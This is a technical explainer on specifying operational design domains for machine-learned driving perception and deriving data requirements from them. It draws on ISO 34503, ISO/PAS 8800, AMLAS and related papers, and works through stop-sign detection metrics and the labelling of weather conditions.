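# Specifying operational design domains for machine-learned perception and covering them with data

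## What an operational design domain is and why learned perception needs data requirements

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which an automated vehicle can drive itself, including the roads, weather, time of day and traffic. Outside those conditions, a human takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the car industry's commonly accepted definition, from the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard J3016 (2021). That definition covers the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function".

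The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) provides a common vocabulary for writing ODDs in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). The standard is meant mainly for level 3 systems, where a human must take over on request, and level 4 systems, which don't need a human to take over. (A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD would have no limits.) The standard breaks an ODD down into attributes, each of which is a named dimension, such as rain intensity, with a set or range of permitted values. The attributes fall into three families. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions, signs and lane markings. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the moving objects, including the automated vehicle itself.

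Take an invented function that drives a car on motorways in daylight. Its ODD might look like this:

| Family | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Motorway only |
| Environment | Rain | None, or light rain below 2.5 mm/h |
| Environment | Daylight | Sunrise to sunset |
| Moving objects | Own speed | Up to 110 km/h in the dry, up to 80 km/h in light rain |
| Moving objects | Other traffic | Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles |

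The ODD needs a numeric limit for rain, such as the 2.5 mm/h given for light rain in an ISO 34503 example. Under the standard, permitting an attribute at a high level also permits everything beneath it, so an ODD that lists "rain" without a limit permits driving in a cloudburst. Attributes can also depend on one another, as speed depends on rain here.

The table leaves pedestrians out because ISO 34503 describes motorways as busy roads that prohibit pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. But a driver whose car has broken down may well be standing on the hard shoulder. The standard has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the real conditions of the place where a vehicle will operate, and it states that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs there.

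A vehicle can enforce parts of an ODD directly. A rain sensor and a clock can show that the rain is too heavy or that the sun has set, and a few lines of ordinary code can then prompt the driver to take over. Inside the ODD, however, the vehicle depends on a perception model to detect the traffic around it, and the ODD affects that model only indirectly.

### What a perception model does and how developers score it

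A perception model turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a camera-based road sign detector. The first step evens out light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image, and it may reject an image that is too dark or too noisy. The detector then outputs four coordinates for each object that define a rectangle around it (a bounding box), and a classifier assigns a label from a fixed list. Later software combines these results with information from other channels into a continuously updated record of objects and their positions, which the vehicle uses to make decisions.

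Developers mostly build such detectors as deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Nobody sets those numbers by hand. Developers collect images, have people mark the correct boxes and labels, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network's output comes close to the human labels. A loss function scores the error on each image, and training drives down the average over all n images:

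average loss = (loss on image 1 + … + loss on image n) / n

Training data are the images developers use to fit and tune the model. Test data are images they keep separate to assess how it performs on images that were not used to fit or tune it.

A missed detection is a real object for which the model outputs no box, and a false detection is a box that matches no real object. On a motorway, a miss can end in a collision with a stationary lorry, while a false detection can make the car brake hard in front of the traffic behind. To count either error, a tester has to decide when a box matches an object, usually by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Two equal squares offset sideways by half their width score one third. Testers commonly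 count a match when the IoU is at least 0.5.

Recall is the share of real objects that the model detects, and precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object. Suppose the test images contain 200 vehicles and the model outputs 225 boxes, of which 180 match a vehicle. Recall is 180/200, or 90%, which leaves a miss rate of 10%. Precision is 180/225, or 80%. The network gives each box a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developers. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision.

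Mean average precision (mAP) removes the dependence on that choice. It summarises precision over all levels of recall for each class of object, then averages over the classes. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it is a poor measure of safety, because missing a motorcycle directly ahead lowers the score no more than missing one on the opposite carriageway. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, similarly point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than misreading it as 70.

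### Why a written condition does not reach the model

In conventional software, engineers specify what the program must do, programmers write code that does it, and a reviewer can trace each requirement to the lines that implement it. A perception model has no lines of code that implement individual requirements. Specifying the correct output for every possible input is infeasible for all but the most trivial uses of machine learning, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). Nobody can write down what a motorcycle looks like from every angle and in every light, so developers use examples instead.

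The examples then do much of the work of a specification. Sort the training images of the motorway function by weather, and the average loss becomes:

average loss = (share of dry images × average loss on dry images) + (share of rain images × average loss on rain images)

If there are no rain images, the second term vanishes, even if the ODD explicitly permits light rain, because the ODD's text is not an input to the optimisation. Having only a few rain images is not much better. Suppose 300 images out of 100,000 show rain, and the model starts with the same average loss on rain and dry images. Cutting the loss on dry images by 0.2% then lowers the overall average more than halving the loss on rain images does.

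Abrecht and colleagues contrast this with safety engineering, which typically treats risk as the product of exposure (how often a situation arises) and severity (how bad the outcome would be). Standard training weights every image equally, so a situation's frequency in the dataset stands in for its exposure. Severity has no effect unless developers add weights to the loss function or include more images of dangerous situations than ordinary driving would supply.

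A model trained on dry roads may still work in the wet, because neural networks often carry over much of what they learn in one condition to similar ones, and developers can imitate some conditions by altering existing images. How much carries over has to be measured and doesn't depend on what the ODD says, so the conditions a model can handle may differ from those the ODD specifies. The ODD constrains the model only if developers turn it into data requirements, which are checkable statements of what a dataset must contain, each traceable to a safety requirement.

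*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* proposed a version of this idea in 2018 as an amendment to ISO 26262, the standard for hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Software safety requirements for a learned component would combine the strongest partial description of its behaviour that engineers can give with a specification of the datasets for training, validation and testing.

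Even careful requirements leave something out. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements engineers use to build and check it. For example, a requirement to detect every motorcycle on the motorway doesn't specify whether to include a motorcycle strapped to a trailer, or a photograph of one on the side of a lorry. Human drivers settle such questions without noticing them, so people seldom write them down.

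Machine-learning practice often treats requirements as implicit in the data. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this approach, since developers do not have to spell everything out, but they think it is a significant problem for rare events such as safety incidents. Developers must still show that the system controls the risk of those events, and they need concrete requirements to do so. Sometimes nobody had thought of a requirement when the data were collected. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets lack electric scooters for this reason, and a detector trained on such data would generally label the rider a pedestrian.

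### The world in words and the world in pixels

Hawkins distinguishes a perception model's semantic input space from its syntactic input space. An ODD in the ISO 34503 format defines the semantic input space, which is the operating environment as people describe it, such as a motorway in light rain and daylight. The syntactic input space is the form in which data reach the model, including image size, resolution and file format. This form depends on the vehicle's sensors, so fitting a new camera changes the model's inputs even though the ODD stays the same.

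In theory, an ODD corresponds to a set of images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing by camera, defines this set as all images that comply with the ODD. Engineers can check whether a single image complies by using metadata recorded with it or characteristics of the image itself, but they cannot feasibly list the whole set. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three colour channels, can take 256 to the power of 6,220,800 forms, a number with about 15 million digits. Almost all of these forms are noise, and no rule written in terms of pixel values identifies the ones that show a motorway in light rain.

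Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description, and that its purpose is to guide data collection. A team that records in many real situations also captures low-level detail that nobody specified, such as spray from a lorry's wheels or glare off wet asphalt. They expect less of this detail from a test track or a simulator. People therefore write data requirements in semantic terms, but have to meet them with pixel data.

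*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) sets two conditions. First, developers must sample their data from a well-defined operational design domain (ODD) that they have validated, since a requirement derived from the wrong ODD yields the wrong data. Second, the rest of the system must pass the model only the kinds of inputs considered during development.

### The standards and a trap in their vocabulary

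ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but still falls short of its task. In its causal model, as Abrecht and colleagues summarise it, a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component produces an incorrect output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In the motorway function, the triggering condition might be low sun on a wet road, the weakness might come from having too few such images in training, and the incorrect output might be a missed motorcycle.

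ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It sets out principles for arguing that a particular system is safe but leaves the detailed requirements to each project, because applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 moves the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. It also criticizes the specification for assuming that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, an assumption that may not hold for level 3 systems.

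AMLAS is a method from the University of York, not a standard. A development team follows its six stages, from safety requirements to deployment, to produce a safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the component is safe for a given use in a given environment.

The term "validation data" causes confusion across all these documents because "validation" has different meanings in machine learning and safety engineering. In machine learning, developers use validation data to tune a model, such as by choosing its settings or deciding when to stop training. In safety engineering, validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. A safety engineer who hears that a model scored well on its validation data may therefore accept the score as evidence of fitness, even though the developers tuned the model to achieve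 it.

The meaning of "development data" also varies between sources. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues use the term only for data used in training and tuning. They separate this from "internal test data", which developers use for their own checks, and "verification data", which developers learn nothing about while building the model. Abrecht and colleagues count test sets as development data too. It is safer to call all data used to fit or tune the model training data, and to reserve "test data" for data kept out of development and used as evidence. By that rule, AMLAS's internal test data are closer to training data, because developers consult them repeatedly to choose among candidate models.

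Engineers work in roughly this order, though they may return to an earlier step at any point. They derive data requirements from the ODD, label recorded data with the conditions they show, and measure how much of the ODD the data cover. Where they find gaps, they collect or synthesise more data. They then test the model one condition at a time, which requires knowing how many samples of a rare condition they need, and look for causes of failure that the ODD does not name. They may then have to redraw the ODD. The results go into the part of the safety case that argues that the data are sufficient. This process assumes a separate perception model that outputs labelled objects. End-to-end driving models, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor input into a path or vehicle controls, may not contain one, and many learned systems outside driving do not. It is an open question how much of the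 method applies to these systems.

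## Turning an operational design domain into data requirements

Engineers derive data requirements in four steps. They start with a hazard, such as a car driving past a stop sign, and set a safety requirement on perception that keeps the risk acceptably low. They translate that into requirements on the model's performance and robustness, and then work out what the data must contain for a model to meet them. The ODD affects every step because it determines how many stop signs the car will pass, how fast it may be going when it reaches one, and the weather in which the camera must detect it.

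ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins describes it, requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance, that allows for changes when the safety requirements change or a deployed system exposes a shortage. Developers must identify the properties of the data that affect safety and analyse how and why the dataset could fall short, and which safety requirement each shortfall could violate. They then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those shortfalls, each traceable to an AI safety requirement. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, add a check in the opposite direction, that every requirement engineers allocate to a learned component should have a corresponding model requirement, data requirement or both.

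### From a missed stop sign to a detection rate

The road sign detector in Hawkins's example, which he wrote for the British Standards Institution, has to find stop signs on UK roads. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 yields the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The permitted chance of missing any one sign follows from that:

chance of missing a sign = permitted misses per 1,000 miles / stop signs per 1,000 miles

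Hawkins gives neither number. If the analysis permitted one miss and the car passed 500 signs, the permitted chance of missing each sign would be 0.2%. An ODD with more stop signs per mile would require a lower chance per sign to keep the number of misses the same.

The camera supplies many frames as the car approaches each sign, so the system architect also decides how many frames must contain a detection before the car acts. Top speed and braking performance on a bad surface determine how far from the sign this has to happen. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

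- **SR1:** The component correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where no stop sign exists on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The system detects stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 limits false detections. Its wording is ambiguous, but it probably requires at least 99% of frames without a sign to be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that allows a false detection every ten seconds on average, so later software would have to reject isolated ones.

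Hawkins doesn't show the arithmetic behind the 95%, but Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center does for a similar problem in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. His example is an aircraft braking system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the learned component to fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The camera must pick up the sign from 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking use up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second for detection. The component processes 12 images and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least 6.

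The component therefore fails when the model misses the sign in 7 or more of the 12 images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of one another:

chance of no confirmation = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick i images out of 12. The sum equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit for p at 0.1, where the sum drops to about 0.5 in 10,000, and so requires a recall of at least 0.9 in testing. He also calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to ensure that the chance of the measured miss rate being off by more than 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) is at most 1 in 1,000.

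This derivation is the clearest available link between a safety target and a model score, but it depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, and 12 images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light. If the model always missed a sign in all 12 images or in none, the chance of failure would be 0.1, which is 500 times the target. Much weaker dependence also invalidates the result. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the model misses it in every image, the per-image miss rate rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the component fails at least once in 1,000 operations, which is five times the target. With the 95% from SR1, the same formula gives a chance of missing a stop sign of about one in two million, which is not credible. A per-image miss rate is only useful alongside knowledge of the conditions that make a model miss the same sign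 in successive images.

### From a detection rate to a model score

Those conditions belong in a robustness requirement. Hawkins and colleagues separate it in AMLAS from a performance requirement: the performance requirement sets a score, and the robustness requirement covers inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. In the stop-sign case, the performance requirement (MLR1) is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. The robustness requirement (MLR2) is that the model reaches this score across six features:

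| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins chose mean average precision (mAP) because it combines recall, precision and localisation, so one number can serve as a proxy for SR1, SR2 and SR3. He adds that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold. That would be difficult because an mAP of 0.90 does not imply detection in 95% of frames.

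With only one class, mAP is just the average precision for stop signs, which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the signs with no false detections but never finds the other 10%, however low the developers set the confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90, which passes MLR1 but fails SR1. Because precision never exceeds 1, the area can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches, so a score of 0.90 guarantees only that recall can reach 90%. Raising the requirement to 0.95 would guarantee that recall can reach 95% at some threshold, but that threshold might produce far too many false detections to use on the road.

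The two requirements also cover different signs. SR1 applies to signs within 80 metres on the planned path, whereas average precision pools all signs in the test images. A test set dominated by large, nearby signs could hide poor detection at 70 metres.

Localisation has a similar problem. Developers measure it by IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, but SR3 is in metres. A correctly centred box that is 5% too narrow and 5% too short has an IoU of about 0.90, which is excellent by the usual standard. But if the vehicle judges distance from the apparent size of a sign, that box makes a sign at 80 metres seem more than 4 metres farther away, well outside the 1.2-metre limit. A map or another sensor might correct the error, but it would not show up in the mAP score.

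Hawkins recognises that someone must connect the two measures, and proposes showing that an IoU that violates the mAP limit also violates the distance limit. But for safety, developers need to show the converse, that every unacceptable distance error would violate the mAP limit. Otherwise, a model could pass with dangerous errors.

AMLAS warns that over-reliance on a single measure can produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. It would be safer to keep separate model requirements for recall on signs within 80 metres, false detections per frame, and position error in metres, all measured at the threshold the vehicle will use. Developers could still use mAP to choose between candidate models.

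### From model requirements to data requirements

AMLAS sorts data requirements by four criteria. Relevance is how closely the data match the intended operating domain and the vehicle's equipment. Completeness is how fully they cover the measurable dimensions of that domain. Accuracy mostly concerns the labels, and balance concerns the distribution of samples. Hawkins and colleagues claim only that data meeting all four criteria should make it possible to build a safe model, not that the resulting model will be safe.

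The stop-sign example has five data requirements. The developers in it start from about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all taken on German roads, and check them as follows:

| Data requirement | Criterion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | Relevance | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
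| DR2: All signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | Relevance | Developers look for signs that do not apply in the UK and remove them |
| DR3: Each bounding box contains the entire sign, even if something obscures part of it | Accuracy | Labellers receive training, and reviewers inspect a random sample |
| DR4: Every sign in the UK's 2016 sign regulations has an equal number of samples | Balance | Developers merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
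| DR5: Samples represent each viable combination of the six features | Completeness | Developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones |

The check on DR2 removes foreign signs but cannot show that British signs are present, so an empty dataset would pass. This does little harm for stop signs, because Britain and Germany both use a red octagon with the word "STOP". But Britain's give-way sign has the words "GIVE WAY" on it and Germany's is blank, so deleting images of German signs will not supply the British ones. AMLAS states that developers should also demonstrate that the data contains features specific to the place of deployment, such as the road furniture of the countries where a pedestrian detector will operate. DR2 needs a companion requirement that lists the British signs and sets a minimum number of images for each.

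DR4 comes close to being that companion, because it requires an equal number of images of every sign in the regulations, so no sign can be left out. But the reported check counts only the classes in the German data, so it misses any British sign with no German counterpart. Merging the wildlife warnings also changes the requirement rather than meeting it, since a model trained on the merged class cannot tell those signs apart. This may be safe, but someone has to argue that it is and amend DR4. Equal numbers per class also don't prevent bias within a class. For example, a dataset could contain 1,000 images of every sign and still show all the stop signs in sunshine.

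The check on DR1 is too narrow as well. Hawkins explains in a note that "representative" includes the camera's position on the vehicle, but the check covers only the camera's performance and resolution. Most British signs also stand on the left of the road, where a camera sees them from a different angle. In *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) recommend identifying every difference between the collection equipment and the operational equipment, estimating its effect, and validating the system on data from the operational equipment.

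DR5 is the requirement most directly tied to the ODD, and the most demanding, because the six features have 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. DR5 doesn't specify how many samples each combination needs, so one image of each would satisfy it.

### Refining the ODD to the level of the model

Hawkins draws up the feature table by examining the operating environment for features likely to impair a learned detector. An ODD for the whole vehicle is only a partial source for this table, because it may include attributes that don't affect a camera, such as data connectivity, and omit some that do, such as damage to a sign.

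*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes how to refine an operating domain step by step, from the aircraft to a subsystem, then to a learned component with its pre- and post-processing, and finally to the model itself. Each layer has its own ODD. In the paper's example, a component used at take-off has to work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. There are too few take-offs from below sea level to train a model on, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet, and other parts of the system must handle lower altitudes.

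They then sort data by their relation to these limits. The table gives their aircraft examples beside equivalents for the invented motorway function, which may drive at up to 80 km/h in rain below 2.5 mm/h:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off model | Motorway function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Rain of 1 mm/h at 60 km/h |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Rain at the limit, at 60 km/h |
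| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Rain at the limit, at 80 km/h |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Rain of 5 mm/h |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has moved inside the ODD | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | Rain of 20 mm/h recorded as 2 |
| Novelty | Data within the listed limits that a further parameter would have excluded | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Low sun on a wet road, if the ODD omits sun angle |

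A point's category always depends on the layer being considered. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a corner case for the component that contains it, so the component has to filter out that input and switch to another function. Some corners cannot occur. For example, no aircraft takes off from a runway at 15,000 feet because no runway is that high. Kaakai and colleagues treat such points as outliers, and doing the same is a sensible way to decide which combinations in DR5 are "viable".

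Developers need edge and corner cases in their datasets because the model has to handle them correctly. They should keep inliers and novelties out of the training data, but novelties are very hard to recognise. A monitor in the vehicle generally can't detect them either, because if the engineers had known what to measure, they would have made it a parameter. The main defence against novelties is to look hard for missing parameters during development.

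ISO 34503 can also be a starting point outside driving. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) use its families of attributes to describe where a camera must detect intruding drones. Their system-level ODD includes drones 0.5 to 1 metre in size, between 6 am and 10 pm, in sunny to slightly cloudy weather. They then translate these conditions into ranges for object size in pixels and average brightness, which software can check on every image, and require object positions to be spread uniformly across the frame.

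The team found a serious fault when they checked the positions of objects in the images. In the original data, 70% of the objects sat in a narrow area at the centre, so a model might have learned to expect drones there and missed those entering from the side. The team cropped new images from enlarged versions of the old ones, with the drone in random places, until the positions were uniform. Only then did they split the data into training, validation and test sets. Developers who split in this order have to keep all versions of a photograph in the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of training images.

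The size check shows why units matter. The requirement is that 95% of objects measure between 20 and 100 px², but Belcaid and colleagues accept the dataset because almost 95% of the boxes are smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, which is 10,000 px², or 100 times the required upper limit. They probably mean the length of a side in both places.

The same projection would improve the stop-sign case. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide spans about 19 pixels at 80 metres and 75 pixels at 20 metres. Applying this to SR1 adds a requirement missing from Hawkins's list, that the data include enough signs only about 19 pixels wide.

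### Why training and test data need different proportions

Most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so a dataset that mirrors it contains few examples of difficult ones. This is a defect only for some uses of the data.

Cappi and colleagues allow training data to over-represent situations that are difficult, critical or especially informative. Otherwise, rare conditions barely affect the average loss, so training does little to reduce errors in them. But a model's confidence scores partly reflect how common things were in training, so a model trained on data in which stop signs are far more common than on the road may report stop signs that aren't there. Developers can limit this by choosing the confidence threshold using data with realistic proportions.

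Belcaid and colleagues are stricter and require training data to reflect the distribution of situations in operation. (The two documents share a contributor, Eric Jenn.) Their own case doesn't need so strong a rule. The harm came from having too few drones near the edges of the image, and having plenty there would have helped whether or not they were evenly distributed.

Test data are another matter, because they have to support a claim about performance on the road. Cappi and colleagues recommend that operating conditions appear in the test data in the proportions expected in operation. The alternative is to reweight the results. Developers divide the test data into strata, which are parts that share a condition such as heavy rain, measure the miss rate in each, and weight it by exposure, here the stratum's share of real encounters with signs:

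miss rate on the road = sum over strata of (exposure × miss rate in the stratum)

Suppose 2% of encounters with stop signs happen in heavy rain, and the model misses 20% of frames there and 3% elsewhere. The miss rate on the road is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.3%, which satisfies SR1. If half the test images show heavy rain, the unweighted miss rate is 11.5% and the model appears to fail. But a test set of 5,000 signs in natural proportions would contain only about 100 in heavy rain, too few to measure that stratum well. Over-sampling rare conditions and then reweighting the results to match natural proportions is usually better.

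But the weighted average must not be the only result. This model passes overall but misses one frame in five in heavy rain, and misses that cluster in one condition are the dangerous ones, as the dirty-sign example showed. There must therefore also be a robustness requirement that applies to each condition separately.

Reweighting can't supply a rate for a stratum with no samples, and it assumes that the images in a stratum are typical of it. In the stop-sign case, people outside the development team build the final test set and add images at the extremes of the feature ranges, as well as combinations that trouble human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. These images are good for finding failures, but the foggy ones are harder than typical foggy images, so weighting them by the frequency of fog would overstate the miss rate. Developers should keep such images apart from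 the random sample they use to estimate performance on the road.

### Making dataset properties measurable

In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm try to turn the dataset properties named in ISO/PAS 8800 into indicators with pass and fail criteria. They list nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability.

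First they grade published datasets and tools by the evidence available for each property. Evidence counts as explicit only if the publication contains a concrete mechanism or a versioned artefact that supports the property. For nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, two widely used collections of driving data, they find explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. They find only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness, and none of independence between training and test data. The properties that connect a dataset to an ODD are therefore among the least supported.

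Then they write dataset requirements and trace each one upstream to a requirement on the AI system. The second, DSR 02, requires the training and validation datasets for a model that assigns a class to every pixel to contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. The pass rule is:

pass = (total images ≥ 10,000) and (annotated images = total images)

One row of their case study reads:

| Test case | Total images | Annotated images | Result |
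|---|---|---|---|
| TC 02.7 | 11,000 | 9,500 | Fail (incomplete annotation) |

The check failed because 1,500 images were never annotated. Deleting them all would leave 9,500 images, which is below the minimum, so the team has to annotate at least 500 of them and remove any that remain unannotated. A script can run this check every time the dataset changes, and the result is unambiguous.

The weak point is in the data requirements themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues have reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they give no calculation for that number. Ten thousand annotated images of dry roads at noon would pass. DSR 03 has a similar gap. It covers pedestrians up to 70% hidden, and the tests reject a sample at 70.1%, but a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible also satisfies it.

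Developers could fix both requirements by adding a minimum for each condition, such as a minimum number of images in light rain or of pedestrians who are 50% to 70% hidden. They would derive each minimum from the miss rate the safety requirement permits. To check that the data meets these minimums, they would need to know how hard it was raining in each image and how much of each pedestrian was visible.

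## Labelling recorded data with operating conditions

An image file doesn't contain the rainfall rate or the type of road. Developers have to log such conditions while driving or add them afterwards, from sources that supply different attributes and make different mistakes:

| Source | Attributes | Resolution | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle signals | Rain (from the wipers), ambient light, speed, position | Under a second | Wipers run in spray from other vehicles |
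| Maps | Road type, lanes, speed limit | One stretch of road | The map is out of date, or the position falls on a parallel road |
| Weather radar and stations | Rain intensity, visibility | Minutes, and hundreds of metres or more | A local shower goes unrecorded |
| Human annotators | Anything visible | One image or object | Annotators disagree about intensity |
| Trained classifiers | The attributes in their training labels | One image | Accuracy drops on unfamiliar places and cameras |
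| Vision-language models | Anything a prompt can describe | One image | Answers depend on the wording and on other conditions |

Some attributes can be labelled without judgement. The time and the vehicle's position are enough to calculate whether the sun is up, which determines the daylight attribute of the motorway function, but rain is much harder to label.

### Vehicle signals and weather records

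*Vehicles as sensors* (Bartos, Park and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of telling whether it is raining on a car, using data from 69 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, during three summer storms. Two reviewers independently watched the dashboard video for drops hitting the windscreen, and the study used their findings as ground truth.

| Source | Share of rain detected | Share of dry periods correctly recorded as dry |
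|---|---|---|
| Wipers | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| Weather radar | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| Rain gauges | 44.5% | 96.7% |

The gauges, which belonged to private weather stations, missed more than half of the rain, although they were within 2 kilometres of the car and reported about every five minutes. The city had only two official gauges, which reported every 15 minutes at best, so tags based on official records could well be worse.

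Bartos and colleagues found that wiper speed predicts rain intensity poorly, so it can't show whether rain is below the motorway function's limit of 2.5 mm/h. Radar and gauges give an intensity, but only as an average. If it rains at 12 mm/h for one minute and then stops, the five-minute average is 2.4 mm/h. That average puts the whole period inside the ODD, even though the rain was nearly five times the limit for the first minute. Many newer cars have optical sensors that can measure the rate directly, and developers should log their output if they can.

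A word such as "heavy" also covers a wide range. The natural-rain recordings used in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) go up to 20 mm/h, while *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) describes images taken on a test track in artificial rain of 64 mm/h. If "heavy" meant anything above 10 mm/h, both datasets would contain heavy rain, but results from one would be a poor guide to results from the other. Storing the measured value and applying the threshold later is better, because developers can then change the threshold without relabelling the data. To measure conditions on a test track, *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) used weather stations, visibility measurements and instruments that measure raindrop size. Ordinary test drives rarely have such equipment.

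Developers can't recover distinctions that a label scheme has merged. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, labels weather as clear, dusty, snowy or "rain and moisture". Developers can't tell from the last label whether rain was falling or the road was merely wet, and no label suits a foggy image.

### Human labels and the classifiers trained on them

*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent effort to label weather by eye. Three annotators labelled each of 503,875 images, taken from 227 public videos, on 13 criteria. Twelve concern the weather and its effects, such as precipitation intensity, ground condition, glare and water on the windscreen, and the thirteenth is the camera's viewpoint.

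Developers keep a label if at least two of the three annotators chose it. If all three differ, they mark the attribute "unknown" or drop it. If each annotator independently mislabelled 10% of images with the same wrong class, a majority vote would cut the error rate to 2.8%. But annotators tend to err on the same ambiguous images, so the gain is probably smaller. The final label also doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous, and dropping three-way splits removes some of the most ambiguous cases. Developers who keep all three votes can later check whether a result depends on disputed images.

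Weather type is nearly balanced across the dataset, but road spray and water or snow on the windscreen are strongly imbalanced. Ouattara and colleagues compensate by giving rare classes more weight in training.

Ouattara and colleagues' best classifier reaches an average F1 score of about 0.99 on their own test images. (F1 combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score.) This score can't be taken at face value, because all 227 videos supply both training and test images. Training images from the same video are about 63 frames apart on average, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, so most test images show a scene that also appears in the training images. The classifier may therefore partly be recognising the video. It also scores 0.99 on precipitation intensity, although Ouattara and colleagues call intensity highly subjective, with a fuzzy boundary between medium and high.

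The same classifier scores 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98 on three outside datasets, and the weakest of the other designs scores 0.76. Some of the errors come from different labelling conventions, such as whether fog with rain counts as fog. The outside tests cover only four weather types, so nobody knows how well the classifier judges intensity in new places. Ouattara and colleagues are now building a dataset that links road cameras to nearby weather stations, which would provide labels in mm/h.

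### Vision-language models as taggers

A vision-language model takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text. Developers can add an attribute to the labels by editing the prompt, without new training data.

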